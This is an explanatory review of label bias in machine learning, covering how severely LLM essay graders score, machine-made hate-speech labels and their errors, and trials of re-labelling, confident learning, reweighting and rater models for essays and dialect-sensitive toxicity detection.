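Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how severely different models score the same essays with the same prompt. The study covered 977 Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 American essays from *ASAP*. Sunkavalli also tested whether the models could continue the essays from memory and found no sign that they had memorised them.

The next table gives results for four *ASAP* tasks and 11 models. Each figure is a percentage of the task's score range. The second and third columns show how far a model's average score fell below the human raters' average.

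| *ASAP* task | Least severe model | Most severe model | Spread between models | Difference between two human raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.3 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 26.7 | 22.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 23.9 | 38.9 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 1.0 |

Every model scored more severely than the human raters on every task. But the last two columns exaggerate how much more the models differed from one another than the raters did, because the extremes of 11 scorers will normally lie further apart than two scorers do. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations and found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the trained raters. Even this ratio may be too high, because in large scoring programmes many people usually supply the first and second scores. If that happened here, individual raters' severity largely averaged out, and 1%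 understates how much two individual raters would differ.

Developers often choose a model by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but correlation does not measure severity. It depends on how far each score lies from its scorer's average, so it stays the same if a model scores every essay higher or lower by the same amount. Suppose human raters give three essays 400, 600 and 800 points. One model gives them 430, 630 and 830, and a second gives them 211, 411 and 611. Both correlate perfectly with the human scores. If the pass mark is 600, the first model passes two students, as the raters do, but the second passes only one.

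On the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model's offset was 30 points too high and the most severe model's was 189 points too low. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 models that scored these essays had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Weighted kappa falls when one scorer is harsher than the other, but it doesn't show which one is harsher or by how much.

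A new version of a model can also be more or less severe than the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The prompt was identical, so the difference must come from the model or from how the provider ran it. A developer who scored one year's essays with the old version and the next year's with the new one could mistake this difference for a sharp decline in students' writing.

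### Correcting severity with a few human scores

If a model is consistently too severe, developers can have people score a random sample of essays, calculate the average difference and add it to all the model's scores. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-scored essays developers would need to detect such an offset, by finding the smallest sample for which a 95% interval for the average difference excluded zero. The median was 10 essays for *ASAP 2.0* and 5 for *ELLIPSE*. Small offsets required far more essays. Llama 3.1 70B with the full scoring guide had an offset of 0.05 points, which took 515 essays to detect in one part of *ASAP 2.0* and 1,460 in the other.

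Detecting an offset takes less data than measuring it accurately. If the differences between model and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the margin of error is about half a point with 10 essays. That is enough to detect a one-point offset, but a correction based on those essays could be wrong by half a point. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 250 essays.

Kucia and colleagues proposed this correction without testing it, but Sunkavalli tested it on the Brazilian essays. Without correction, the models' typical error (root mean squared error) was 191 points. Adjusting each model's average reduced it to 167 points with 10 human-scored essays and 160 with 100. Ten essays gave about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 did. Most of the error remained in both cases because the models also disagreed with the human scores on individual essays.

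The effect on pass/fail results was larger. With the pass mark at 600, 56% of all essays had passing human scores but failed under one severe model. Correction with 100 essays cut this share to 10%, but another 16% of all essays then passed despite failing human scores.

Adding the same number to every score also leaves the differences between groups unchanged. In the ETS comparison, adding 0.9 points to GPT-4o's scores would bring most groups close to their human averages, but Asian American students would still be 0.2 points below theirs. Developers could calculate a separate correction for each group, but using different rules for different students may be unacceptable or illegal. Separate corrections would also copy any bias in the human scores. If raters took half a point off essays written in a dialect and the model did not, the correction would add the same penalty to the model's scores.

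### Training a classifier on machine-made labels

Running a large model on millions of comments is expensive, so developers sometimes use one to label training data for a smaller classifier. The large model then replaces the human annotators, and the classifier can learn the large model's errors.

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. The models' instructions were to answer "No" if they were unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. Human annotators labelled 500 of the comments and found 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic. On average, the models missed 80% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones.

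The researchers blame the instruction to default to "No". It may have contributed, but the human annotators had the same rule and still found far more hateful comments than the models did. The models also differed from each other, with Claude marking 33 comments as sarcastic and Gemini only two. Repeating the labelling without the rule would show how much of the problem it caused.

Pramanik and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on the machine-made labels. On the 500 human-labelled comments, the classifiers' macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No") was about 0.48 for both hatefulness and sarcasm. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about the same. Their accuracy was roughly 90% or more, but only because most comments are neither hateful nor sarcastic.

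Missing labels on this scale can produce such a classifier, because one-sided errors can keep its output below one half even for clearly hateful comments. But hateful comments were also rare in the data, and a classifier can fail to learn a rare category even from perfect labels. The researchers did not train a comparison classifier on human labels, so the study doesn't show how much of the failure came from the machine-made labels.

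### How labelling errors change research conclusions

Social scientists also use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. Suppose a researcher compares posts from two communities, and 20% of the posts in each are toxic. A model detects 90% of the toxic posts in both, but it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in the first community and 10% in the second. The model would label 22% of posts as toxic in the first and 26% in the second. With 10,000 posts from each, this false difference would be highly statistically significant, and labelling more posts would make it look more certain.

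Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one human labels supported. This happened for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false positives, and wrong conclusions were most likely for results near the significance threshold.

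The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. Even so, a dishonest researcher who tried several models and a few rewordings of the prompt could have found an effect for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. Agreement between human annotators did not predict which tasks were low-risk.

Researchers can correct for labelling errors if people also label a random sample of the texts. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate of an average is

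(average machine label for all *N* texts) + (average of human label minus machine label for the *n* sampled texts).

In the second community, the machine labels would be about 6 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimate would fall from 26% to 20%. With 500 human-labelled posts, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 using the human labels alone. The machine labels therefore add some precision but cannot make up for a small human sample.

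Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate corrections of this kind. Both brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased the share of real effects that the analysis missed, by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for combining human and machine labels without correction.

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. In the formula, the machine's errors cancel on average, leaving the average human label. If annotators wrongly mark an extra 5% of the second community's posts as toxic because they misread its dialect, the corrected estimate will be about 25%, however large the sample. The study by Baumann and colleagues has the same limitation. It counts a conclusion as correct whenever it matches the human labels, so a machine label that avoided the annotators' bias could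 count as an error.

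## Trials of re-labelling and removing training examples

A developer who suspects label bias in a training set can replace the doubtful labels or remove those examples. Success is hard to measure when the test labels share the bias, because a model that has lost the bias should agree with them less often. A convincing trial needs test labels from people who do not share the original annotators' bias, and few trials have had them.

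### Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect or race

In their 2019 study of hate-speech data, Sap and colleagues tested whether extra information changes how people label African American English (AAE). They drew 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta collections and asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One set of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's dialect as estimated by software, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five workers from each set rated each tweet.

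The table gives the results for AAE tweets. The means count "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

| Information given | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Mean | Offensive to the worker: "yes" | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text only | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information lowered the mean for "offensive to anyone" by a fifth. Only the information about race significantly changed how offensive workers themselves found the tweets.

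Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers may simply have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the instructions in both the dialect and race conditions mentioned race, so workers could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The experiment had no reference labels from AAE speakers, which would help show whether the information improved workers' understanding of the tweets or only made them lenient. Better understanding should lower ratings for harmless tweets but keep them high for real insults. Leniency would lower ratings for both, and a model trained on those ratings would miss abuse written in the dialect. Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so the effect on a model's bias and accuracy is unknown.

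### Re-labelling tweets by translating them

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) retrained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. They used 86,000 tweets from the Founta collection and merged the "hateful" and "abusive" labels into a single toxic label.

The researchers had GPT-3, an early large language model, translate the African American English (AAE) tweets into white-aligned English. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, the researchers changed the label to non-toxic. This assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label. In one such tweet, GPT-3 replaced a swearword that meant "like" with the word "like". The procedure changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with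 84%.

The researchers compared re-labelling with methods that leave the labels unchanged. In debiased training, a simple model receives only the estimated dialect as input. The main model trains alongside it and learns to rely on other evidence, and the researchers then discard the simple model. Filtering methods keep only a third of the tweets. One of them, AFLite, removes tweets whose labels simple classifiers predict correctly. Another, DataMaps, sorts tweets by how much probability a model gives to the recorded label during training. "Hard" tweets are those whose recorded label consistently gets a low probability.

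In the table, the false positive rate and F1 use the original annotators' labels. The last three columns use tweets by people who reported their own race.

| Training data or method | F1 | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original data | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
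| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite third | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Hard third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Easy third | 91.9 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 7.8 |
| Re-labelled | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Re-labelling produced the lowest false positive rate and the smallest gap between authors, and F1 fell by only 0.7 points. Zhou and colleagues warn that the test labels are biased, so even that drop may overstate the loss in performance.

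The comparison by authors' race avoids those labels, but it assumes that both groups' tweets are equally toxic. It is also small. If African American authors wrote 9% of the 12,000 tweets tested, in line with their share of the survey, the fall from 12.6% to 10.6% amounts to about 22 tweets. After re-labelling, the model still flagged African American authors' tweets 1.5 times as often as white authors'.

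The trial also did not include a model trained on random label changes, so it does not show how much the translations contributed. Changing 954 AAE labels from toxic to non-toxic would probably make a model flag less AAE even if the researchers had picked the tweets at random. Zhou and colleagues present the method only as a proof of concept and advise against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE.

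The correlation between AAE and the toxic label was 0.41 in the original data, 0.35 in the re-labelled data and 0.29 in the hard third of tweets kept by filtering. Yet the model trained on that third had almost the same racial gap as the original model, so weakening an association in the training data does not guarantee a matching change in the model's output.

The researchers also tried debiased training against swearwords. It cut the false positive rate on tweets with swearing from 65% to 44%, but F1 on all tweets fell from 92.3 to 85.6. Excell and Al Moubayed's deletion of offensive words lowered performance far less, but it did not narrow the gap between men's and women's labels.

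### Removing essays with suspect comments

Examples likely to carry a bias are easier to remove when something marks them. In the Polish sentiment audit, the marker was a politician's name. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, instead used raters' comments on the essays. Their collection has 1,840 essays by Brazilian high-school students. Each essay had one rater, who scored it from 0 to 10 and wrote a comment to justify the score.

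A linguist compiled five lists of Portuguese expressions that can reveal a rater's subjectivity, such as words for "unfortunately" and "absolutely". A program measured how close each comment's wording was to each list, which gave five numbers per comment. The researchers grouped essays by the difference between the rater's score and a scoring model's, and averaged the five numbers within each group. They then removed the essays whose comments were furthest from their group's average and retrained the model.

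They tested the results on ordinary ratings and on 50 separate essays that three expert linguists had scored. The experts had unlimited time, were told to be impartial, and had not scored any training essays. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa for the most accurate of five kinds of model.

| Share of training essays removed | Agreement with ordinary raters | Agreement with experts |
|---:|---:|---:|
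| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 20% | 0.393 | 0.562 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 40% | 0.384 | 0.569 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

The model's agreement with ordinary raters fell while its agreement with the experts rose, as one would expect if the removed scores were biased. A developer with only the ordinary ratings would have concluded that the method failed. The other four kinds of model showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.03 to 0.05 in agreement with the experts when the researchers removed 30% of the essays.

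However, 50 essays is a small sample, and Amorim and colleagues selected essays that the experts scored similarly, so these may be unusually clear cases. The best removal rate also comes from the same 50 essays. They did not test random removal, although losing data at random would not normally improve a model.

It is also unclear what kind of error they removed, since a comment with unusual wording may come from a prejudiced rater or from a careless one, whose errors would be noise. The study does not compare groups of students, so it cannot show whether scoring became fairer to any of them. Because the method detects departures from the average comment, it would miss a prejudice that most raters express in the same way.

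### How confident learning finds doubtful labels

Most datasets have no raters' comments. Confident learning needs only the texts and labels, because it looks for labels that a model finds improbable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels and use it to calculate the probability of every possible label for each example.
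2. For each label, average its probability over the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each example, find the labels whose probability exceeds their threshold. The most probable of these is the estimated true label. If no label qualifies, the example has no estimate.
4. Count the examples with each combination of recorded and estimated label, and scale the counts to match the number of examples with each recorded label. The scaled counts estimate how often annotators confuse one label with another.
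5. Remove the examples whose recorded and estimated labels differ, or use the scaled counts to decide how many of the least probable labels to remove. Then retrain the model.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.80 for "toxic" and 0.90 for "not toxic". If a comment labelled toxic has a 0.95 probability of being not toxic, the procedure removes it. If that probability is 0.70, neither label reaches its threshold and the comment stays.

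This is nearly the opposite of training on the hard third of tweets, which keeps the examples with improbable labels. An improbable label may be a mistake or a correct label on an unusual text. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, keeping the hard tweets gave the second-lowest false positive rate for AAE. Removing them might have discarded many of the harmless AAE tweets that annotators had labelled correctly.

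### When most annotators share the bias

Confident learning looks for labelling errors using a model trained on those same labels. If most annotators make the same mistake, the model learns it too and assigns low probability to the correct labels.

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 toxic and 7,000 harmless comments in standard English, and annotators label 95% of each group correctly. It also has 1,000 harmless comments in a dialect. The model can recognise the dialect but cannot distinguish between the comments written in it. A well-trained model gives each kind of comment a probability of being toxic equal to the share that annotators labelled toxic. The table shows what confident learning does as annotators mislabel more of the dialect comments.

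| Dialect comments labelled toxic | Threshold for "toxic" | Threshold for "not toxic" | Dialect comments removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 50 with wrong labels |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.92 | None |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 100 with correct labels |

When annotators mislabel 5% of the dialect comments, the model gives "not toxic" a probability of 0.95, which exceeds the threshold, and the procedure finds all 50 mistakes. At 20%, the probability is 0.80, and the procedure finds none of the 200 mistakes. At 90%, it removes the only dialect comments with correct labels, so every dialect comment left in the training set is labelled "toxic". The method can therefore miss a bias when far fewer than half the labels are wrong, and it can make the bias worse when most of them are.

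Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by training a separate model on each group's examples. They run both models on the whole dataset and remove any example that either model flags. They also adjust the thresholds to keep more correct labels to which the models give a low probability, since these often belong to the disadvantaged group. In the example, a model trained only on standard English might classify the dialect comments as harmless and flag the 900 wrong labels. This would work only if the model could interpret the dialect's words and they meant the same in both varieties. The model trained on the biased labels could still flag correct labels.

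The researchers tested the method on four datasets of tabular records. In one experiment they changed 40% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. The table gives each method's error rate, followed by the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The last column shows the results for Jiang and Nachum's reweighting method.

| Dataset | Ordinary confident learning | Separate models for each group | Reweighting |
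|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult (income) | 21.5%, 0.16 | 17.5%, 0.09 | 17.5%, 0.10 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 32.1%, 0.19 | 30.1%, 0.16 | 41.2%, 0.04 |
| Law (passing the bar exam) | 22.3%, 0.31 | 9.2%, 0.08 | 9.4%, 0.01 |
| Credit (default) | 20.3%, 0.02 | 18.9%, 0.01 | 21.4%, 0.02 |

Separate models made fewer errors and had a smaller gap than ordinary confident learning on every dataset. Reweighting had a clearly smaller gap than Zhang and colleagues' method on COMPAS and Law, but its error on COMPAS was 11 points higher. The COMPAS and Law results contradict the paper's further claim that its method consistently had the smallest fairness violations.

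The comparison does not include a model trained on the biased labels without correction, so the results do not show whether ordinary confident learning reduced the bias or made it worse. The researchers also flipped labels at random, but real annotators make more consistent mistakes, which would be harder to find.

### Re-labelling by large language models

A language model can check a dataset's labels independently if it has not been trained on them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined GPT-4 and three other models to check factual-consistency labels, which record whether a text agrees with its source. They flagged a label when the models gave a different one with high confidence.

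Two of the researchers then examined the disagreements without seeing the original labels or the models' labels. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels in the four datasets were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the original labels that differed from the models' labels were wrong.

Nahum and colleagues also retrained smaller models after removing the flagged examples or reversing their labels. Performance (AUC) rose by up to 4%, and reversing labels worked better than removing examples when the confidence threshold was high. Making the same changes to random examples did not help. Because of this control, the trial gives stronger evidence that the method found real mistakes than the translation and essay trials do.

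The test labels were only partly independent, however. The researchers checked an example only if the language models disagreed with its original label, so any mistake that the annotators and models shared stayed in the test set as a correct answer. That may matter little for factual consistency, but shared mistakes are more likely in judgements of dialect. In Törnberg's experiment, 18 of 19 language models rated the same messages more toxic in AAE than in standard English.

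Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that such a bias carries over into classifiers. They had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put AAE tweets into categories such as "hate" and "offensive" more often than tweets in standard English, and had a higher false positive rate for AAE.

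Okpala and Cheng also told the language models about a tweet's dialect. The models then labelled more AAE tweets as hateful or offensive, whereas the same kind of information had made human workers label fewer that way. Developers therefore cannot assume that instructions which reduce bias in people will also reduce it in a language model.

More specific labelling criteria may help. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) describes a small trial in which a text counted as toxic only if it was both aggressive and directed at someone else, so swearing about one's own bad luck did not count. Two linguistics students who applied these criteria to 400 tweets agreed on 92.5% of them, while two annotators without criteria agreed on 76.5%.

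GPT-4 then labelled 1,942 texts using the criteria, including 295 Reddit posts in AAE, and Hou trained RoBERTa on these labels. The model's macro-F1 was 0.84 against one student's labels and 0.86 against the other's. RoBERTa trained on 2,438 tweets with the original Davidson labels scored 0.73 and 0.74. But the students had followed the same criteria as GPT-4, so their labels are not an independent test. The two training sets also contain different texts, so the improvement may not come from the labels alone. Hou reports no separate scores for AAE.

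The students agreed with the original Davidson labels less often than chance would predict, with kappas of −0.09 and −0.04. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ratings by workers who saw only the text correlated at 0.59 with the Davidson labels. Different criteria can reduce agreement, but agreement below chance suggests that Hou may have matched or coded the original labels incorrectly.

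### Labels from new groups of annotators

Developers can also ask people who know a community's language to relabel the texts. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), African American annotators fluent in AAE labelled the emotions in tweets dense with features of the dialect. Their labels were less strongly linked to the dialect's uses of profanity than were other annotators' labels or the output of emotion-detection models. This suggests that labels from AAE speakers could teach a model to rely less on swearwords as a sign of anger.

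When the researchers tested models against these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion-detection model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on general American English and 60% on AAE. The AAE labels came from people who know the dialect, so they are better evidence than the labels in most toxicity audits. But if a different group labelled the general American English tweets, some of the gap could reflect a difference in how readily the two groups see anger.

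In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three groups of American raters, divided by self-described identity. All three groups rated the same comments, and the researchers trained models on each group's ratings. Raters' identity significantly affected their ratings of comments that mentioned identity groups. Like Binns and colleagues' comparison of men and women, this design cannot show whose judgement should count.

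Suvarna and colleagues argue that labels should reflect the judgement of the group that a post targets. Besides comparing members' labels with outsiders', they tested the model trained on members' labels on three datasets that other researchers had labelled. The training raised the language model's F1 from 70.1 to 74.2 on ToxiGen, from 74.3 to 76.0 on HateModerate and from 49.7 to 53.8 on Counter-Context. These gains show that the training also helps the model match labels from people other than the study's own annotators. But the researchers did not run these tests on the model trained on outsiders' labels, which might have improved as much.

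Replacing outsiders may not be necessary, because training on the majority vote of members and outsiders gave almost the same accuracy as training on members' labels alone. The majority vote used six ratings per post instead of three, so it probably contained less random error, which may have made up for the outsiders' different standards. Comparing it with the majority vote of six members per post would show how much the outsiders' votes reduced accuracy.

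## Trials of reweighting and of models of the individual annotator

Developers can also correct for biased labels without replacing or deleting any. They can reweight the training examples, or they can use a rater model, which estimates each scorer's habits from the record of who gave each score and adjusts for them. Both methods cost less than collecting new labels, but they depend on assumptions about what unbiased labels would look like.

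### Reweighting on benchmark data

Jiang and Nachum tested their reweighting method on five datasets, which covered bank marketing, reoffending, crime rates, credit risk and income. None contained text. They compared reweighting with an uncorrected model, a method that adjusts a finished model's output, and a method that adds a fairness penalty to training. Across four fairness criteria, reweighting produced the smallest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons.

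The table gives the results for demographic parity. The violation measures how far the groups' shares of positive predictions depart from the overall share.

| Dataset | Error, uncorrected | Error, reweighted | Violation, uncorrected | Violation, reweighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 31.5% | 35.4% | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| Communities (crime rate) | 11.6% | 30.1% | 0.421 | 0.011 |
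| German (credit risk) | 24.9% | 25.2% | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| Adult (income) | 14.2% | 16.5% | 0.117 | 0.004 |

On the crime data, reweighting nearly removed the violation but made the model almost useless. A positive label there means a crime rate in the top 30%, so a model that never predicted high crime would have an error of about 30% and no violation. The errors in the table are measured against the original labels, so if those labels were biased, some of the added error could be an improvement, but there is no way to check this from the data.

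Jiang and Nachum therefore ran one experiment in which they knew the true labels. They took MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". A model trained on the altered labels classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. Reweighting raised accuracy to 96.2%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss.

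However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers gave the method the correct proportion of twos among the images, 10%, and chose the altered images at random. A developer of a toxicity filter rarely knows what share of a dialect's comments is actually toxic, and annotators' mistakes are not random.

Reweighting may still have a legal advantage over re-labelling. Jiang and Nachum point out that a court could regard changed labels as falsified data, whereas their method leaves the annotators' labels unchanged.

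### Reweighting phrases in hate-speech data

In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, Mozafari and colleagues (2020) applied a different kind of reweighting to text. Their method needs no information about dialect or race. It finds two-word phrases that occur mostly with one label and gives more weight to tweets that contain such a phrase but have a different label.

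Suppose a phrase appears in ten tweets and annotators labelled nine of them offensive, so the phrase has a 90% association with "offensive". If the tenth tweet gets a weight of 9 and the others keep a weight of 1, the association falls to 9/18, or 50%. The algorithm chooses weights for all tweets at once to make each phrase's strongest association as weak as possible, with a penalty on very large weights.

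The researchers trained BERT classifiers with and without the weights, on the 2017 Davidson collection and on a combination of two collections by Waseem and colleagues. They then ran the classifiers on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in white-aligned English. The table gives the average probability that the classifiers assigned to each label.

| Training collection and label | AAE, before | White-aligned, before | AAE, after | White-aligned, after | Ratio, before | Ratio, after |
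|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waseem, racism | 4.9% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| Davidson, hate | 5.8% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Davidson, offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 19.3% | 10.6% | 2.5 | 1.8 |

For the sexism label in the Waseem data, the ratio fell only from 2.9 to 2.6. Nobody had labelled the 20,000 tweets for toxicity, so these figures are not error rates. Like the earlier audits of this kind, the comparison assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

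Reweighting lowered F1 on the collections' own test labels from 81 to 78 for Waseem and from 91 to 86 for Davidson. A drop would be expected if the model had stopped copying a bias in those labels. But the method also weakens correct associations, because it treats a slur that is nearly always hateful the same way as a harmless dialect phrase. Labels from AAE speakers would be needed to tell how much of the drop came from removing bias and how much from lost accuracy. The researchers also tried four versions of BERT and reported the one that did best on bias, which may make the reduction in bias look larger than it would be on new data.

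Reweighting can do little where the bias is strongest. If annotators labelled every tweet containing a certain phrase as offensive, the association is 100% whatever the weights. If they labelled one such tweet in 50 as inoffensive, that tweet would need a weight of 49 to balance the phrase, and it alone would then determine what the model learns about the phrase. In the Davidson collection, where annotators probably labelled at least 88% of AAE tweets as offensive, many dialect phrases could have few or no inoffensive examples.

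### Combining a few trusted labels with many biased ones

A developer with a small set of careful labels and a large set of poor ones has to decide how to combine them. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) compared several ways of doing so, using Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

They kept the original human labels for 46,232 comments and treated those labels as trusted. For another 878,620 comments, they replaced the human labels with the output of neural networks trained on other comments in the collection, and they stopped the training early. Such networks tend to exaggerate the link between toxicity and mentions of certain identities, so the machine-made labels were more biased than the human ones.

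A model trained only on the trusted 5% had an AUC (ranking accuracy) of about 94.2%. Adding all the biased labels without distinguishing them from the trusted ones gave nearly the same result. Training the model on everything and then fine-tuning it on the trusted labels alone raised AUC to 94.9%. After fine-tuning, how the model had handled the biased labels in the first stage made little difference.

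Fine-tuning did not remove the bias against identity groups. Given one harmless comment that mentions a group and one that does not, an unbiased model would score the first as more toxic half the time. Every model in the study did so between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time. The model never trained on the biased labels did slightly better than the others on this measure.

That model had almost the same gap as the others, so most of the gap must come from something other than the machine-made labels. One possible source is the trusted labels, which came from ordinary crowdworkers and which Nanda and colleagues call less biased rather than unbiased. The study therefore measures how well a model can recover the crowd's judgements from a distorted copy. A small set of labels from people without the crowd's bias might have a larger effect.

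Fine-tuning also helped less when the biased labels were closer to the human labels. When the researchers made new biased labels that agreed with the human labels 95.5% of the time instead of 95%, the gain in AUC over mixing the two sets fell from 0.6 points to 0.1.

### A statistical model of each rater

Essay-scoring researchers often know which rater gave each score, so they can separate an essay's quality from its raters' habits. In *アノテータのバイアスを考慮した記述・論述式自動採点手法* (a Japanese paper on scoring that accounts for annotator bias), Okano and Uto (2021) do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing agencies use to compare students who answered different questions.

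In their model, the probability that rater *r* gives essay *j* a score of *k* out of *K* is

*P*ⱼᵣₖ = exp[Σₘ₌₁ᵏ αᵣ(θⱼ − βᵣ − *d*ᵣₘ)] / Σₗ₌₁ᴷ exp[Σₘ₌₁ˡ αᵣ(θⱼ − βᵣ − *d*ᵣₘ)].

The formula is easier to read as a comparison of two neighbouring scores:

log(*P*ⱼᵣₖ / *P*ⱼᵣ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = αᵣ(θⱼ − βᵣ − *d*ᵣₖ).

- θⱼ is the quality of the essay.
- βᵣ is the rater's severity. When αᵣ is 1, a rater who is one unit more severe has odds of giving the higher score that are 2.7 times lower.
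- αᵣ is the rater's consistency. When it is close to zero, the scores barely depend on the essay's quality.
- *d*ᵣₖ is a threshold for moving from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has a low threshold for leaving the bottom score and a high one for giving the top score.

The researchers first fit this model to all the ratings to estimate θ for every essay. They then train a scoring engine to predict θ, rather than the raters' raw scores, from the text. For a new essay, the engine predicts θ, and the formula converts it into the average score that the whole panel of raters would be expected to give.

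An example with a simpler, additive version shows how the first step works. A harsh and a lenient rater both score essays A and B, but only one of them scores C and D.

| Essay | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Average raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | – | 3 | 4 |
| D | – | 3 | 3 | 2 |

On the two shared essays, the lenient rater gives 2 points more than the harsh rater. If the raters' severities average zero, the harsh rater takes off 1 point and the lenient rater adds 1. Essays C and D have the same raw score, but after adjustment C's score is 2 points higher than D's. An engine trained on the raw scores would learn from misleading labels for both essays.

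### A test with redrawn raters

The method requires knowing which rater gave each score, and the public *ASAP* essays do not include that information. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* notes that it is unclear even whether the same people scored all of the essays. Okano and Uto therefore hired 38 native English speakers on Mechanical Turk to score 1,805 *ASAP* essays again on a five-point scale, with three to five raters per essay. The raters had no training, according to *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (Uto and Aramaki, 2024), which later used the same ratings. Individual raters' correlations with the original scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.81.

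Okano and Uto estimated each rater's severity, consistency and thresholds from all the ratings. They then made ten datasets by randomly drawing one rater's score for each essay, and trained engines on each dataset with and without the rater model. If an engine depends little on who marked the training essays, its ten versions should give similar scores to the same essay. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of versions for three of the nine kinds of engine. LSTM is an older type of neural network, and EASE is an engine with hand-designed features.

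| Engine | Kappa, raw scores | Kappa, rater model | QWK, raw scores | QWK, rater model | Typical difference, raw scores | Typical difference, rater model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.629 | 0.790 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.311 | 0.159 |
| LSTM | 0.697 | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.237 | 0.142 |
| EASE | 0.851 | 0.879 | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.307 | 0.085 |

The rater model roughly halved the root mean squared difference between two BERT versions, from 0.31 to 0.16 points. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) improved much less, and it fell slightly for one engine not shown in the table. Shrinkage may explain part of this discrepancy. An estimate of θ based on a single rating lies closer to the average than the rating does, so engines trained on such estimates produce scores that are closer together. Even a worthless engine that gave every essay almost the same score would have a very small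 root mean squared difference.

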